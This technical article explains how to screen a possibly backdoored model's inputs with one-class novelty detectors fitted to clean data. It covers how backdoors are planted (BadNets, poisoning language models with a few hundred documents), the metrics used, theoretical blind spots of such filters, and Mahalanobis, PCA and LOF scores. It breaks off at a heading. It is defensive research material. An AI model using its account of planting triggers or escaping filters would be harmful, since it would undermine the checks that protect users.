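# Filtering poisoned inputs at deployment with one-class novelty detectors fitted to clean data

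## Backdoored models and the filter in front of them

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels, an object in the scene, a phrase, or a transformation of the whole input, such as a colour filter. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its user expects. One defence is to screen the model's inputs without changing the model. The defender fits a detector to examples known to be free of triggers ("clean" examples), and the detector scores each incoming input by how much it differs from them. Statisticians call this a one-class novelty detector because it learns from normal examples alone.

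### A stop sign with a yellow square

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built one of the first backdoors of this kind. They used 8,612 images of US stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They superimposed a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign in some of the training images, and relabelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. To fit this mixture, a network has to learn one rule for ordinary signs and another for the square. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

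An ordinary accuracy test misses this because the user tries the model on held-out images, none of which carries the square, so the second rule never applies. On clean images the backdoored network averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. When the trigger was a picture of a flower instead, the backdoored network averaged 90.2%, slightly better than the network without a backdoor. With the yellow square, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, a drop hidden by the average. To notice it, the user would need a network without a backdoor for comparison, and would then have little reason to use the suspect one.

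In the road-sign case, the attacker trained the model. This can happen when a user sends data and a network design to an outside firm and gets trained parameters back, or downloads a finished model. The trainer can alter the data, change the training settings or write parameters by hand. Retraining for a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored network from US to Swedish road signs, it scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A clean network adapted the same way scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

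An attacker can also take no part in the training and instead slip poisoned examples into data that the victim collects, and may not need many. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not.

It is easy to confuse those planted examples with the inputs that later set the backdoor off. Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, write the difference down. Let f be the function that puts the trigger into an image. The attacker picks a part Ω of the training set S, replaces every x in Ω with f(x), and trains on

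S_b = (S − Ω) ∪ {f(x) : x ∈ Ω},

where the altered images carry the attacker's label. Those are poisoned training examples. Once the model is in use, the attacker takes some fresh image x and submits x* = f(x), which is a poisoned input. The same function produces both. But a poisoned training example comes with a label and helps to shape the model's parameters, whereas a poisoned input has no label and leaves the parameters alone. Their numbers are also unrelated. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, put triggers into 15% of the training images in each class and then tested their filter on equal numbers of clean and poisoned inputs. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a poisoned input would turn up in real use.

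### What the defender has to work with

The defender has a model and does not know whether it contains a backdoor. The attacker chose the trigger, the output it should produce and the share of training data to poison. The defender does not know any of these choices and has no example of the trigger to learn from. The threat model that Fu and colleagues set out in 2020 slightly offsets this disadvantage by assuming that the attacker cannot see the defender's validation data or change the network after handing it over.

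The defender does have a clean validation set, a small collection of trusted, trigger-free examples. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) describe this as a standard assumption in *SoK*, their survey of backdoor defences. The size of the set varies widely. In 2020 Fu and colleagues used 5,000 images for a digit-recognition task with ten classes and 25,000 for ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes. Their 2023 method fits its detectors to 30 images and uses 100 more to choose the threshold, whatever the task. One task was to recognise 1,283 people, so most of them cannot appear in the clean set.

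The defender needs a reason to trust those clean examples. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a method for testing models before use, assumes that the attacker supplies a few clean samples with the backdoored model. If a supplier's samples contained the trigger, a detector fitted to them would treat the trigger as normal. Even with clean samples, the filter depends on the assumption that clean validation data and clean deployment data share one distribution while poisoned inputs come from another.

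The methods also need different levels of access to the model. The 2020 method uses the network's hidden features, the numbers it computes in its inner layers. The 2023 method needs only the final label, which is often all a commercial service returns. In both cases, inputs arrive one at a time and the filter has to decide on each before anyone acts on the model's output, so it cannot wait for a cluster of suspicious inputs to build up.

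### Screening inputs and the alternatives to it

A defender could also intervene at other points. *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting models, groups defences by whether they act before training, after training, or while the model is in use.

Defenders who train their own models can search the training set for poisoned examples and remove them before training. Someone who downloaded a finished model usually has no training set to search.

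After training, a defender can test the model as a whole and reach one verdict on it. *DeBackdoor* does this, as does *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), which tests an object-detection model using its raw predictions, a few benign images and a record of how often each kind of object occurred in the training data. If the model appears to be backdoored, the user can discard it or try to remove the backdoor without losing the useful skill, by fine-tuning the model or removing parts of the network.

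Some defenders try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. They have to assume something about what triggers look like to make the search tractable. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) point out in *BaDExpert* that these methods frequently fail when the real trigger transforms the whole image.

Screening, also called "online defence" or "input-level detection", checks each input separately while the suspect model stays in service. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a final firewall. Screening can still involve training an additional model. Xie and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on deliberately mislabelled clean examples, so that the copy unlearns the normal task but keeps the backdoor, and then use it to help judge inputs. The model that serves users keeps its original parameters.

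A defender can combine these approaches, for instance by testing the model first and filtering only if it looks suspicious. But the test may wrongly flag a clean model, so it matters how much a filter reduces accuracy when there is no backdoor. When Fu and colleagues tried their 2023 filter on a digit-recognition network without a backdoor, accuracy dropped from 98.95% to 95.86%.

### From input to decision

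Before deployment, the defender takes measurements on every clean validation example, fits the detector to them and picks a threshold. After deployment, the filter takes the same measurements on each new input, turns them into an anomaly score and compares it with the threshold. It then either lets the model's answer through or flags the input.

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, filters inputs to speech models and assumes that the defender can see only the model's predicted label. It distorts each recording in 11 ways (added noise, a different room echo, a change of speed and so on), mixes it 15 times with other people's speech, and checks each time whether the label changes. A clean recording should keep its label under mild distortion and tend to lose it under heavy mixing. Many triggers make a recording lose its label under mild distortion, keep it under heavy mixing,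 or both. Two one-class detectors, fitted only to the responses of benign recordings, turn the 26 results into two scores, which are combined in a weighted average. The defender decides what share of clean inputs it is acceptable to flag and uses held-out benign recordings to set the threshold to match.

This filter has to run the suspect model many times on altered copies of a recording before it can release the model's answer to the original. It sits between the model's output and whoever would act on that output, so the phrase "in front of the model" is a little imprecise.

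A higher anomaly score means the input is less like the clean data. Some researchers, including Fu et al. (2023), instead use a confidence score, which is higher for inputs more like the clean data, and flag inputs below the threshold. Reversing the sign makes the two conventions equivalent.

The simplest response to a flagged input is to reject it, or to return the model's answer marked as untrustworthy. This blocks the attack but does not supply the right answer, so a car that rejects its reading of a road sign must still decide how to act. The alternative is to send the input to a person. In one of their 2020 experiments, Fu and colleagues had a human expert relabel the inputs flagged during the first 20% of the test stream, then retrained part of their defence on them, so the defence no longer relied on clean data alone. For a face-recognition network with sunglasses as the trigger, accuracy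 on clean images in the remaining 80% rose from 84.31% to 88.65%, and the attack's success rate fell from 0.21% to 0.07%.

### Counting catches, false alarms and harm

Suppose a filter screens 1,000 clean inputs and 100 poisoned ones, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed, right answer | Passed, wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 50 | 900 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Poisoned inputs | 90 | 7 | 3 | 100 |

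The three wrong answers in the bottom row are the output that the attacker wanted.

The detection rate is the share of poisoned inputs that the filter flags, which in the table is 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, which is 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Many papers call these the true-positive and false-positive rates. *STRIP* (2019), an early filter, calls the false-alarm rate the "false rejection rate". It also uses a "false acceptance rate", which is the share of poisoned inputs that the filter misses (10% in the table).

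Two further measures describe the model and filter together. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the system answers correctly. It is 900 of 1,000, or 90%, if a flagged clean input counts as a failure. Attack success rate is the share of poisoned inputs for which the system still gives the attacker's chosen output, here 3 of 100. Comparing each measure with and without the filter shows how much the filter lowers attack success and clean accuracy.

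Papers use different denominators for attack success rate. Xie and colleagues exclude inputs whose true class is the attacker's target, which is sensible because an attack hasn't succeeded if the network labels a speed-limit sign with a yellow square as a speed limit. If such inputs stay in a balanced ten-class test, even a perfect model with no backdoor has an attack success rate of 10%.

All four figures depend on the threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms and increases misses. AUROC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, doesn't require choosing a threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. It equals the probability that a random poisoned input scores higher than a random clean one. If three clean inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two poisoned inputs score 3 and 5, the poisoned input scores higher in five of the six clean-poisoned pairs, so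 AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

AUROC can also fall well below 0.5. When Wang and colleagues ran TeCo, a filter designed for images, on speech with a room echo as the trigger, its AUROC was 0.048, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of clean and poisoned inputs the wrong way round. Reversing the sign of its scores would have made it an excellent detector, but a defender with no poisoned examples cannot know that the sign needs reversing.

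A filter with a high AUROC can still raise enough false alarms to be awkward to use. *SpecGuard* (2026) screens queries to a language model by checking how often the model agrees with the words that a smaller, clean model proposes. Across four backdoors, its AUROC was between 0.929 and 0.974. At the thresholds that caught 95% of poisoned queries, it flagged between 3.3% and 9.7% of clean ones.

### Misses that do no harm

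In the table, the filter missed ten poisoned inputs, but only three produced the output the attacker wanted. The other seven carried the trigger, but the model still answered correctly. Fu and colleagues call these null poisoned samples. Their 2023 filter measures how the model behaves on an input, so it has little to detect when the trigger fails to change that behaviour, and missing such an input does little harm.

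In their test with red lipstick as the trigger on a face-recognition network, the filter caught about 88.7% of poisoned inputs and let 11.3% through, but the attack success rate after filtering was only 2.85%. The success rate before filtering was 91.39%, so the trigger had failed on 8.61% of the poisoned inputs even without the filter, and nearly all of these were among the inputs the filter missed. Counting only the inputs on which the trigger worked, the filter caught about 97%.

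The sunglasses trigger gave the opposite result. It worked every time, and the filter caught 91.55% of the inputs, so the attack success rate fell to 8.45%, the share the filter missed. When a filter misses about one in ten poisoned inputs, then, those inputs may cause almost no harm or may cause harm every time, and the detection rate alone does not show which.

Some researchers focus on the poisoned inputs that successfully set off the backdoor. Xie and colleagues define the aim as rejecting these inputs. Wang and colleagues played poisoned recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room, re-recorded them on three phones, and reported 100% detection on the recordings where the attack still worked. This is a reasonable measure, but it differs from the detection rate over all poisoned inputs. For the lipstick trigger, the two differed by about eight percentage points.

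## What the shared-distribution assumption does and does not guarantee

In their 2023 paper, Fu and colleagues assume that the clean validation examples and all clean online inputs are drawn from one distribution, P, and that poisoned inputs are drawn from a different one, Q.

These assumptions are meant to guarantee that the filter passes a clean input with probability at least 1 − ε₁ and flags a poisoned one with probability at least 1 − ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are small. The first assumption is enough to control ε₁. The second does much less to control ε₂, because Q can differ from P in ways that do not affect the filter's score.

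### False alarms depend only on P

A filter of this kind is a hypothesis test on a single input. The null hypothesis is that the input x came from P, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution. The filter computes an anomaly score s(x) and rejects the null hypothesis, which means flagging the input, when s(x) is above a threshold t. If A is the set of all inputs that score above t, then

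false-alarm rate = P(A) and detection rate = Q(A).

Q does not appear in the first expression, so the defender can set t using held-out clean examples alone. The section on thresholds covers how closely the defender can estimate the rate from a finite number of examples.

The guarantee on the false positive rate holds for any score, including a useless one. Suppose the filter ignores the input, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and flags the input if the number is above 0.95. It will flag 5% of clean inputs, as intended, and 5% of poisoned ones.

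Published experiments usually make the first assumption true by design. In 2023, Fu and colleagues chose both of their validation sets at random from the clean data so that they would match the clean test images, and made the poisoned test images by adding triggers to clean ones. This isolates the effect of a trigger well because nothing else differs between the clean and poisoned test images, but it cannot show whether the assumption would hold in deployment. If clean inputs drift from P to another distribution P′, the false-alarm rate becomes P′(A), and the old validation set no longer estimates it.

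### The most that any filter could catch

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same set of inputs:

TV(P, Q) = sup over all sets B of |Q(B) − P(B)|.

The flagged set A is one of those sets, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q).

The distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when some set has probability 1 under Q and 0 under P. If the distance is 0.3, any filter with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 35% of poisoned inputs.

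Extra processing cannot remove this limit. Suppose the defender replaces x with a measurement T(x), such as the model's hidden features or its outputs on altered copies of x. Any rule for flagging T(x) is also a rule for flagging x, so the same bound applies. A good measurement helps because it makes an existing difference easier to find.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that every test must make errors if P and Q overlap, meaning that Q puts any probability where P also has some. (Out-of-distribution detection is the general name for spotting inputs that do not come from the training distribution.) This result alone does not rule out accurate detection, because the best test makes few errors when the overlap, as measured by the total variation distance between P and Q, is slight.

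For a known P and Q, the best test has been known since 1933. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of the two distributions at x, meaning how concentrated their probability is there. The Neyman-Pearson test computes the likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = q(x) / p(x)

and flags x when Λ(x) exceeds a constant, which the tester sets to give the permitted false-alarm rate. No other test with that false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate. One way to see why is to treat false alarms as a budget. Flagging inputs near x costs false alarms in proportion to p(x) and brings detections in proportion to q(x), so the budget should go first to the inputs where q(x)/p(x) is highest.

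The defender can estimate the clean density p from clean examples, but has no examples for estimating the poisoned density q. A filter that flags inputs with low p(x) implicitly assumes that q is uniform, because ranking inputs by 1/p(x) is the same as ranking them by the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) with q held constant. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) traces this interpretation to earlier work by Bishop. The assumption may be a poor one, since an attacker has no reason to spread poisoned inputs evenly over all possible inputs.

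### Two normal distributions

Suppose the filter measures one number for each input. This number follows N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for clean inputs. For poisoned inputs, it follows N(0, 0.1²), which has the same mean and a tenth of the standard deviation.

Suppose clean inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poisoned inputs are drawn from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The obvious novelty detector flags numbers far from zero. With a cutoff of 1.96, it flags 5% of clean inputs but almost no poisoned ones, because a poisoned input would have to land 19.6 standard deviations from its mean. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch more. If the defender instead flags numbers within 0.0627 of zero, the false-alarm rate is again 5%, and the filter catches about 47% of poisoned inputs.

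| Numbers flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Poisoned inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1.96 from zero | 5% | about 0% |
| Less than 0.0627 from zero | 5% | 47% |
| More than 2.24 or less than 0.0313 from zero | 5% | 25% |
| Less than 0.216 from zero | 17% | 97% |

The likelihood ratio is Λ(x) = 10·exp(−49.5x²), which is highest at zero and falls on both sides. The second rule is therefore the Neyman-Pearson test, and 47% is the most that any rule based on x alone can catch at a 5% false-alarm rate. The rule in the last row flags every x where q(x) exceeds p(x), which gives the largest possible gap between the detection and false-alarm rates. That gap is the total variation distance, about 0.80. At 5% false alarms the bound would allow a detection rate of 85%, so even the best test may not reach the bound.

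Both 5% rules satisfy the first assumption and meet the guarantee on clean inputs. The second assumption also holds, since the two distributions are different. The defender cannot determine from the clean data which rule to use. Ranking these inputs by distance from zero gives an AUROC of 0.06, the same kind of reversal as TeCo's on speech.

The rule in the third row splits its false alarms equally between the two ends. It catches 25% of the poisoned inputs in this example. If the poisoned inputs had instead followed N(0, 5²), a much wider spread than that of the clean inputs, it would have caught about 65%, against 70% for the rule that flags only the extremes. Compared with the one-sided rule suited to each case, splitting the false alarms misses many more poisoned inputs in the first case but only a few more in the second. The defender cannot tell in advance which case applies.

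### Every single score has a blind spot

In the example above, at least one rule based on the score worked, but sometimes none does. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score, even one computed with perfect knowledge of P, there are distributions Q ≠ P for which the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold. This result requires the score to give the same value to different inputs, over a range of values that has positive probability under P. A single number computed from a whole image will nearly always meet this condition.

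The proof keeps the distribution of scores fixed and rearranges the inputs that share a score. Suppose the filter takes two independent measurements, each N(0, 1) for clean inputs, and scores an input by its distance from the origin. This is the same as ranking by low p(x), because density falls with distance. Clean points are spread evenly in all directions. Suppose the poisoned points have the same distribution of distances but all lie due east of the origin. The difference would be obvious on a plot, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum, because clean points have zero probability of lying exactly on that line. But the filter uses only distance, so it flags poisoned inputs exactly as often as clean ones.

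Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the proof to show that two different alternatives can share a score distribution with P, and therefore with each other. They also examined real scores from image models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Several standard scores separated each kind of unusual image from ordinary ones with a high AUROC, but the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of a trigger in particular, because another unusual image, such as a photograph of a butterfly, could also set it off.

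Taking more measurements reduces the blind spot, as long as the defender keeps the extra information when combining them. The 2023 filter of Fu and colleagues combines five kinds of measurement into one score, so the result of Zhang and colleagues still applies to it. That result proves that undetectable alternatives exist, but not that any realistic trigger falls in the blind spot, and it doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to produce one that does while keeping the backdoor working.

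### What counts as novel depends on the measurement

Sunglasses are a useful example because they are ordinary. A collection of clean face photographs may include many people wearing them, and if it does, a detector that compares faces would not flag one more as unusual. A model with a sunglasses backdoor responds abnormally to these ordinary photographs by giving different people the same name when they wear sunglasses.

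In 2020 Fu and colleagues tried two checks on such a model. The first was a novelty detector that summarised the hidden features by three measures of their overall size. It missed every poisoned input but raised no false alarms, so a stricter threshold might have caught some of those inputs. The second check trained a new classifier on the hidden features of clean images and flagged an input when its answer differed from the suspect model's. It missed 0.16% of poisoned inputs but flagged 11.6% of clean ones.

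The second check does not work better for every trigger. When the trigger was a box and a circle together in a CIFAR-10 image, the novelty detector missed 0.13% of poisoned inputs, while the second classifier missed 94.26%. The two checks detect different abnormalities, and a trigger may produce either one without the other.

The 2023 filter measures the response more directly. One of its five measurements, called robustness, cuts a region U from the centre of the incoming image z, pastes it into the same place in each of n clean images xᵢ, and records how often the model f gives the altered image the label it gave to z:

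r = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{f(z) = f(xᵢ with U pasted in)}.

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If U contains the trigger but little else that matters, r will be high for a poisoned image, because the trigger produces the same label in other images. A patch of an ordinary face usually does not. With all five measurements, the AUROC for the sunglasses trigger was 0.986. It fell to 0.571, barely better than chance, without robustness, and to between 0.895 and 0.937 without any one of the other four. Only the choice of measurements changed between these tests, while the clean images, the model and the trigger stayed the same.

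Le Lan and Dinh give a mathematical version of this point for filters that flag low-density inputs. Density depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. If an invertible function f relabels every x as f(x), no information is lost, but the density changes to

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where |det J(x)| is the factor by which f stretches the space around x. Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises it. For a single number, the defender could replace each value by the share of clean values below it. The clean data would then be uniform between 0 and 1, every point would have the same density, and a rule that flags low density would have nothing to go on.

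Le Lan and Dinh prove two results. First, if the density p is positive throughout a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), then for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible relabelling of the inputs under which the density equals that score. The defender can therefore get almost any ranking of inputs by relabelling them. Second, in two or more dimensions, for any two points inside the region, some relabelling swaps their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing the true density is therefore not enough to tell which of the two is the anomaly. Both proofs are for continuous inputs and do not carry over directly to text, although they point out that the choice of how to split text into units creates a similar problem.

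"Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection" takes it as a principle that, with unlimited data, an anomaly detector's verdict should not depend on how the input is described. Someone building a backdoor filter could reasonably reject that principle, since they would choose a measurement such as robustness to make triggers stand out. But that choice relies on a guess about triggers that the clean data cannot confirm. The likelihood ratio does not depend on the description, because changing the description multiplies both densities, p and q, by the same stretching factor, which cancels. Computing the ratio still requires a second density q to compare with the clean-data density p.

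Zhang and colleagues disagree with Le Lan and Dinh about how much of this matters in practice. Density models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, often assign higher densities to photographs of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to estimation errors. They argue that one wouldn't expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples, so its true density there should be zero and a perfect model would always detect it. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the distributions are fully separate, since even slight random noise on the pixels gives every image some positive density. Zhang and colleagues' explanation seems more natural for house numbers. It helps less with sunglasses, because P can produce an image of an ordinary person wearing them.

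### When clean examples are enough

So far the defender has had a particular score. A separate question is whether any method that learns from clean examples alone could be sure of finding a good rule, given enough of them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies this question for classifiers with any number of known classes, which includes one-class novelty detection. It defines detection as learnable for a family of pairs (P, Q) if the same algorithm, for every pair in the family, gets as close as desired to the lowest error its available rules allow as the number of clean examples grows.

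If P and Q can be any pair of distributions, detection is not learnable with any non-trivial set of rules, because P and Q may overlap. Even without overlap, detection is not learnable if the set of rules has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), every input is flagged by at least one rule, and there is no upper limit on how many inputs a rule may accept. By contrast, limited complexity normally guarantees success in ordinary classification, where the learner sees examples of every class.

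Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable. With one class, a finite number of possible inputs and no overlap, it is learnable exactly when the set of rules contains essentially every possible rule. This assumes that the set includes the rule that passes everything and, for each input, at least one rule that flags it. Digital images meet the finiteness condition, but this does not help a defender. One method that works in this setting is to memorise the clean examples and flag everything else, which is impractical because there are far too many possible images.

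Another positive result applies when the input space is bounded and the list of possible clean distributions is finite. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each clean distribution, a single rule can come close to the lowest possible error both on clean inputs and against every Q that might accompany that distribution. In the two-normals example, no such rule exists if the defender must allow for both narrow and wide poisoned distributions.

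Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, place no limit on the complexity of the rules and accept a weaker form of success, where the number of examples needed may depend on the unknown distributions P and Q. Even then, it is not enough that P and Q do not overlap. Any finite set of clean examples leaves gaps, and poisoned inputs could lie in any of them. A cautious learner must flag the gaps, which raises many false alarms. If a share π of inputs is poisoned, no method can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π) for every non-overlapping pair. With 10% poisoned, that limit is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a filter that passes everything.

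Their results show what a defender would need to assume in addition:

| Assumption added to "P and Q do not overlap" | Are clean examples enough? | Can the number needed be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| P and Q are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only if P also fits within a known size |
| The density of P, or of Q, varies smoothly to a known degree | Yes | Only if P also fits within a known size |
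| P occupies a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| P occupies a convex region and has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

In the row with a known distance τ, the defender draws a ball of radius τ around each clean example and passes only inputs that fall inside a ball. No poisoned input can be that close to a clean one, so the filter lets none through. As clean examples accumulate, the balls cover more of P and false alarms become rarer. Garov and Chaudhuri note that many practical detectors rely on this kind of geometric separation.

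For backdoors, whether a useful τ exists again depends on how distance is measured. In 2023, Fu and colleagues used a single pixel in the middle of a handwritten digit as one of their triggers. Measured pixel by pixel, the poisoned image is closer to its clean original than that original is to almost any other digit. Balls small enough to exclude the poisoned image would also exclude nearly all new clean digits. The distance may be much larger when measured by the model's responses, but τ depends on Q as well as P, so a defender with only clean examples cannot measure it.

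These are worst-case results, and detectors often do well on benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and the benchmarks may have convenient properties that the general theory does not assume. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) connects the problem to the theory of learning a category from positive examples alone, which Natarajan began in 1987, and also notes that the guarantees hold only under added conditions. It is reasonable to hope that such conditions hold when the unusual inputs are butterflies or house numbers, since nobody chose those images to defeat the detector. That reason does not apply to poisoned inputs, because the attacker chooses the trigger and therefore Q.

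## How one-class detectors turn clean examples into a score

A one-class detector fitted to n clean examples takes a vector x of d measurements, such as a model's hidden features, and returns an anomaly score s(x). Each kind of detector relies on a different assumption about the shape of the clean data.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance treats the clean data as one oval cloud. It needs the mean μ of the clean vectors and their covariance matrix C, which holds the variance of each measurement and records how each pair of measurements varies together:

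μ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ and C = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

The score is

s(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)].

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the mean of the clean data, scaling the distance in each direction by how much the clean data vary in that direction. With a single measurement, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

Suppose two measurements each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so that clean points lie close to the diagonal. Point A is at (2, 2) and point B is at (1, −1). A is twice as far from the mean as B in Euclidean distance (2.83 against 1.41), but its Mahalanobis distance is smaller (2.05 against 4.47). If the clean data are normally distributed, about 12% of clean inputs have a higher Mahalanobis distance than A, but only about one in 22,000 has a higher one than B. Checking the measurements one at a time would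 miss B, because each of its coordinates is only one standard deviation from the mean.

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* that an invertible linear change of the measurements, such as a change of units, does not change the score. This removes some of the arbitrariness that Le Lan and Dinh found in density scores, but a nonlinear change can still change how the inputs rank.

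They also work out how far apart the average squared scores of normal and abnormal inputs will be. If poisoned inputs have mean μ_Q and covariance C_Q, the gap is

tr[C⁻¹(C_Q − C)] + (μ_Q − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ_Q − μ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term comes from a shift in the mean and is never negative. The first is negative when poisoned inputs vary less than clean ones. For the two normal distributions in the previous section, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the gap is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, so poisoned inputs score lower on average.

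### Principal-component reconstruction error

Clean measurements often vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. Principal-component analysis finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in decreasing order of the clean variance along them, λ₁, λ₂, …. The defender keeps the first m directions, projects each input onto the flat surface that they span, and uses the distance to that surface as the score:

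x̂ = μ + Σⱼ₌₁…ₘ vⱼ vⱼᵀ(x − μ) and s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖.

The vector x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and x − x̂ is the residual. In the example above, v₁ runs along the diagonal with variance 1.9, and v₂ runs across it with variance 0.1. With m = 1, A lies on the surface and scores 0, while B projects to the mean and scores 1.41.

The point (10, 10) also scores 0, although its Mahalanobis distance is 10.3. Writing zⱼ = vⱼᵀ(x − μ) for the position of x along direction j shows why:

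squared Mahalanobis distance = Σⱼ zⱼ²/λⱼ over all directions,

squared residual = Σⱼ zⱼ² over the dropped directions only.

The residual is therefore large for inputs that break the usual relationships between measurements, but it misses extreme inputs that preserve them. The value of m determines which directions count toward the residual, and a defender with no poisoned examples has no direct way to tune it. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress an input and rebuild it, gives the same kind of score but uses a curved surface instead of a flat one.

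### Local outlier factor

Clean data may instead form several clusters, some tighter than others. In *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) give an example with a loose cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the dense one. If points in the loose cluster are further from their nearest neighbours than the stray point is from the dense cluster, no single distance cutoff can flag the stray point without also flagging the loose cluster. The ball of fixed radius τ from the previous section has the same weakness. The local outlier factor avoids it by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

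The defender chooses a number of neighbours, k. The k-distance of a point o is the distance from o to its kth nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from p to o is

reach(p, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}.

This is the ordinary distance d(p, o), except that all points very close to o count as equally far away, which reduces the effect of chance variation. If N(p) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of p, the local density of p is the inverse of its average reachability distance to them, and the score is the average ratio of the neighbours' densities to its own:

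density(p) = 1 / [(1/k) Σ_{o in N(p)} reach(p, o)],

LOF(p) = (1/k) Σ_{o in N(p)} density(o) / density(p).

A score near 1 means that the region around p is about as dense as the regions around its neighbours, and a higher score means that it is sparser. Breunig and colleagues defined the score for points within one dataset. A filter instead looks for neighbours only among the clean examples, because otherwise a run of similar poisoned inputs would become one another's neighbours and look normal.

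Take six clean examples with a single measurement each, at 0, 1, 2, 20, 24 and 28, and let k = 2. The nearest neighbours of the point at 0 are at 1 and 2. The point at 1 has a 2-distance of 1, so reach(0, 1) = max{1, 1} = 1. The point at 2 has a 2-distance of 2, so reach(0, 2) = max{2, 2} = 2. The average is 1.5 and the density is 1/1.5, or 0.667. The other points work the same way:

| Clean example | Two nearest neighbours | 2-distance | Average reachability distance | Local density |
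|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.667 |
| 20 | 24, 28 | 8 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 24 | 20, 28 | 4 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 28 | 24, 20 | 8 | 6 | 0.167 |

Two new inputs arrive, at 5 and 32. The input at 5 has reachability distances of 3 and 4 to the points at 2 and 1, so its density is 1/3.5. Its neighbours' densities average 0.583, so its score is 0.583 × 3.5 = 2.04. The input at 32 has a reachability distance of 8 to both the points at 28 and 24, so its density is 1/8. Its neighbours' densities average 0.146, so its score is 0.146 × 8 = 1.17. The input at 32 scores lower even though it is further from its nearest clean example (4 against 3), because a gap of 4 is normal in the loose cluster and a gap of 3 is large for the tight one.

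The six clean examples score between 0.88 and 1.33, a wide range for points that are all normal. Scores fluctuate like this when k is small, and Breunig and colleagues advise using at least 10 neighbours. But a large k can give high scores to points in small groups. In one of their datasets, a separate group of ten points has high scores for every k from 10 to 35, because each point has only nine others in its group and the rest of its neighbours lie outside it. New inputs of a rare but legitimate kind will therefore look normal only if the clean set contains more than k examples of that kind.

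### One-class support vector machine

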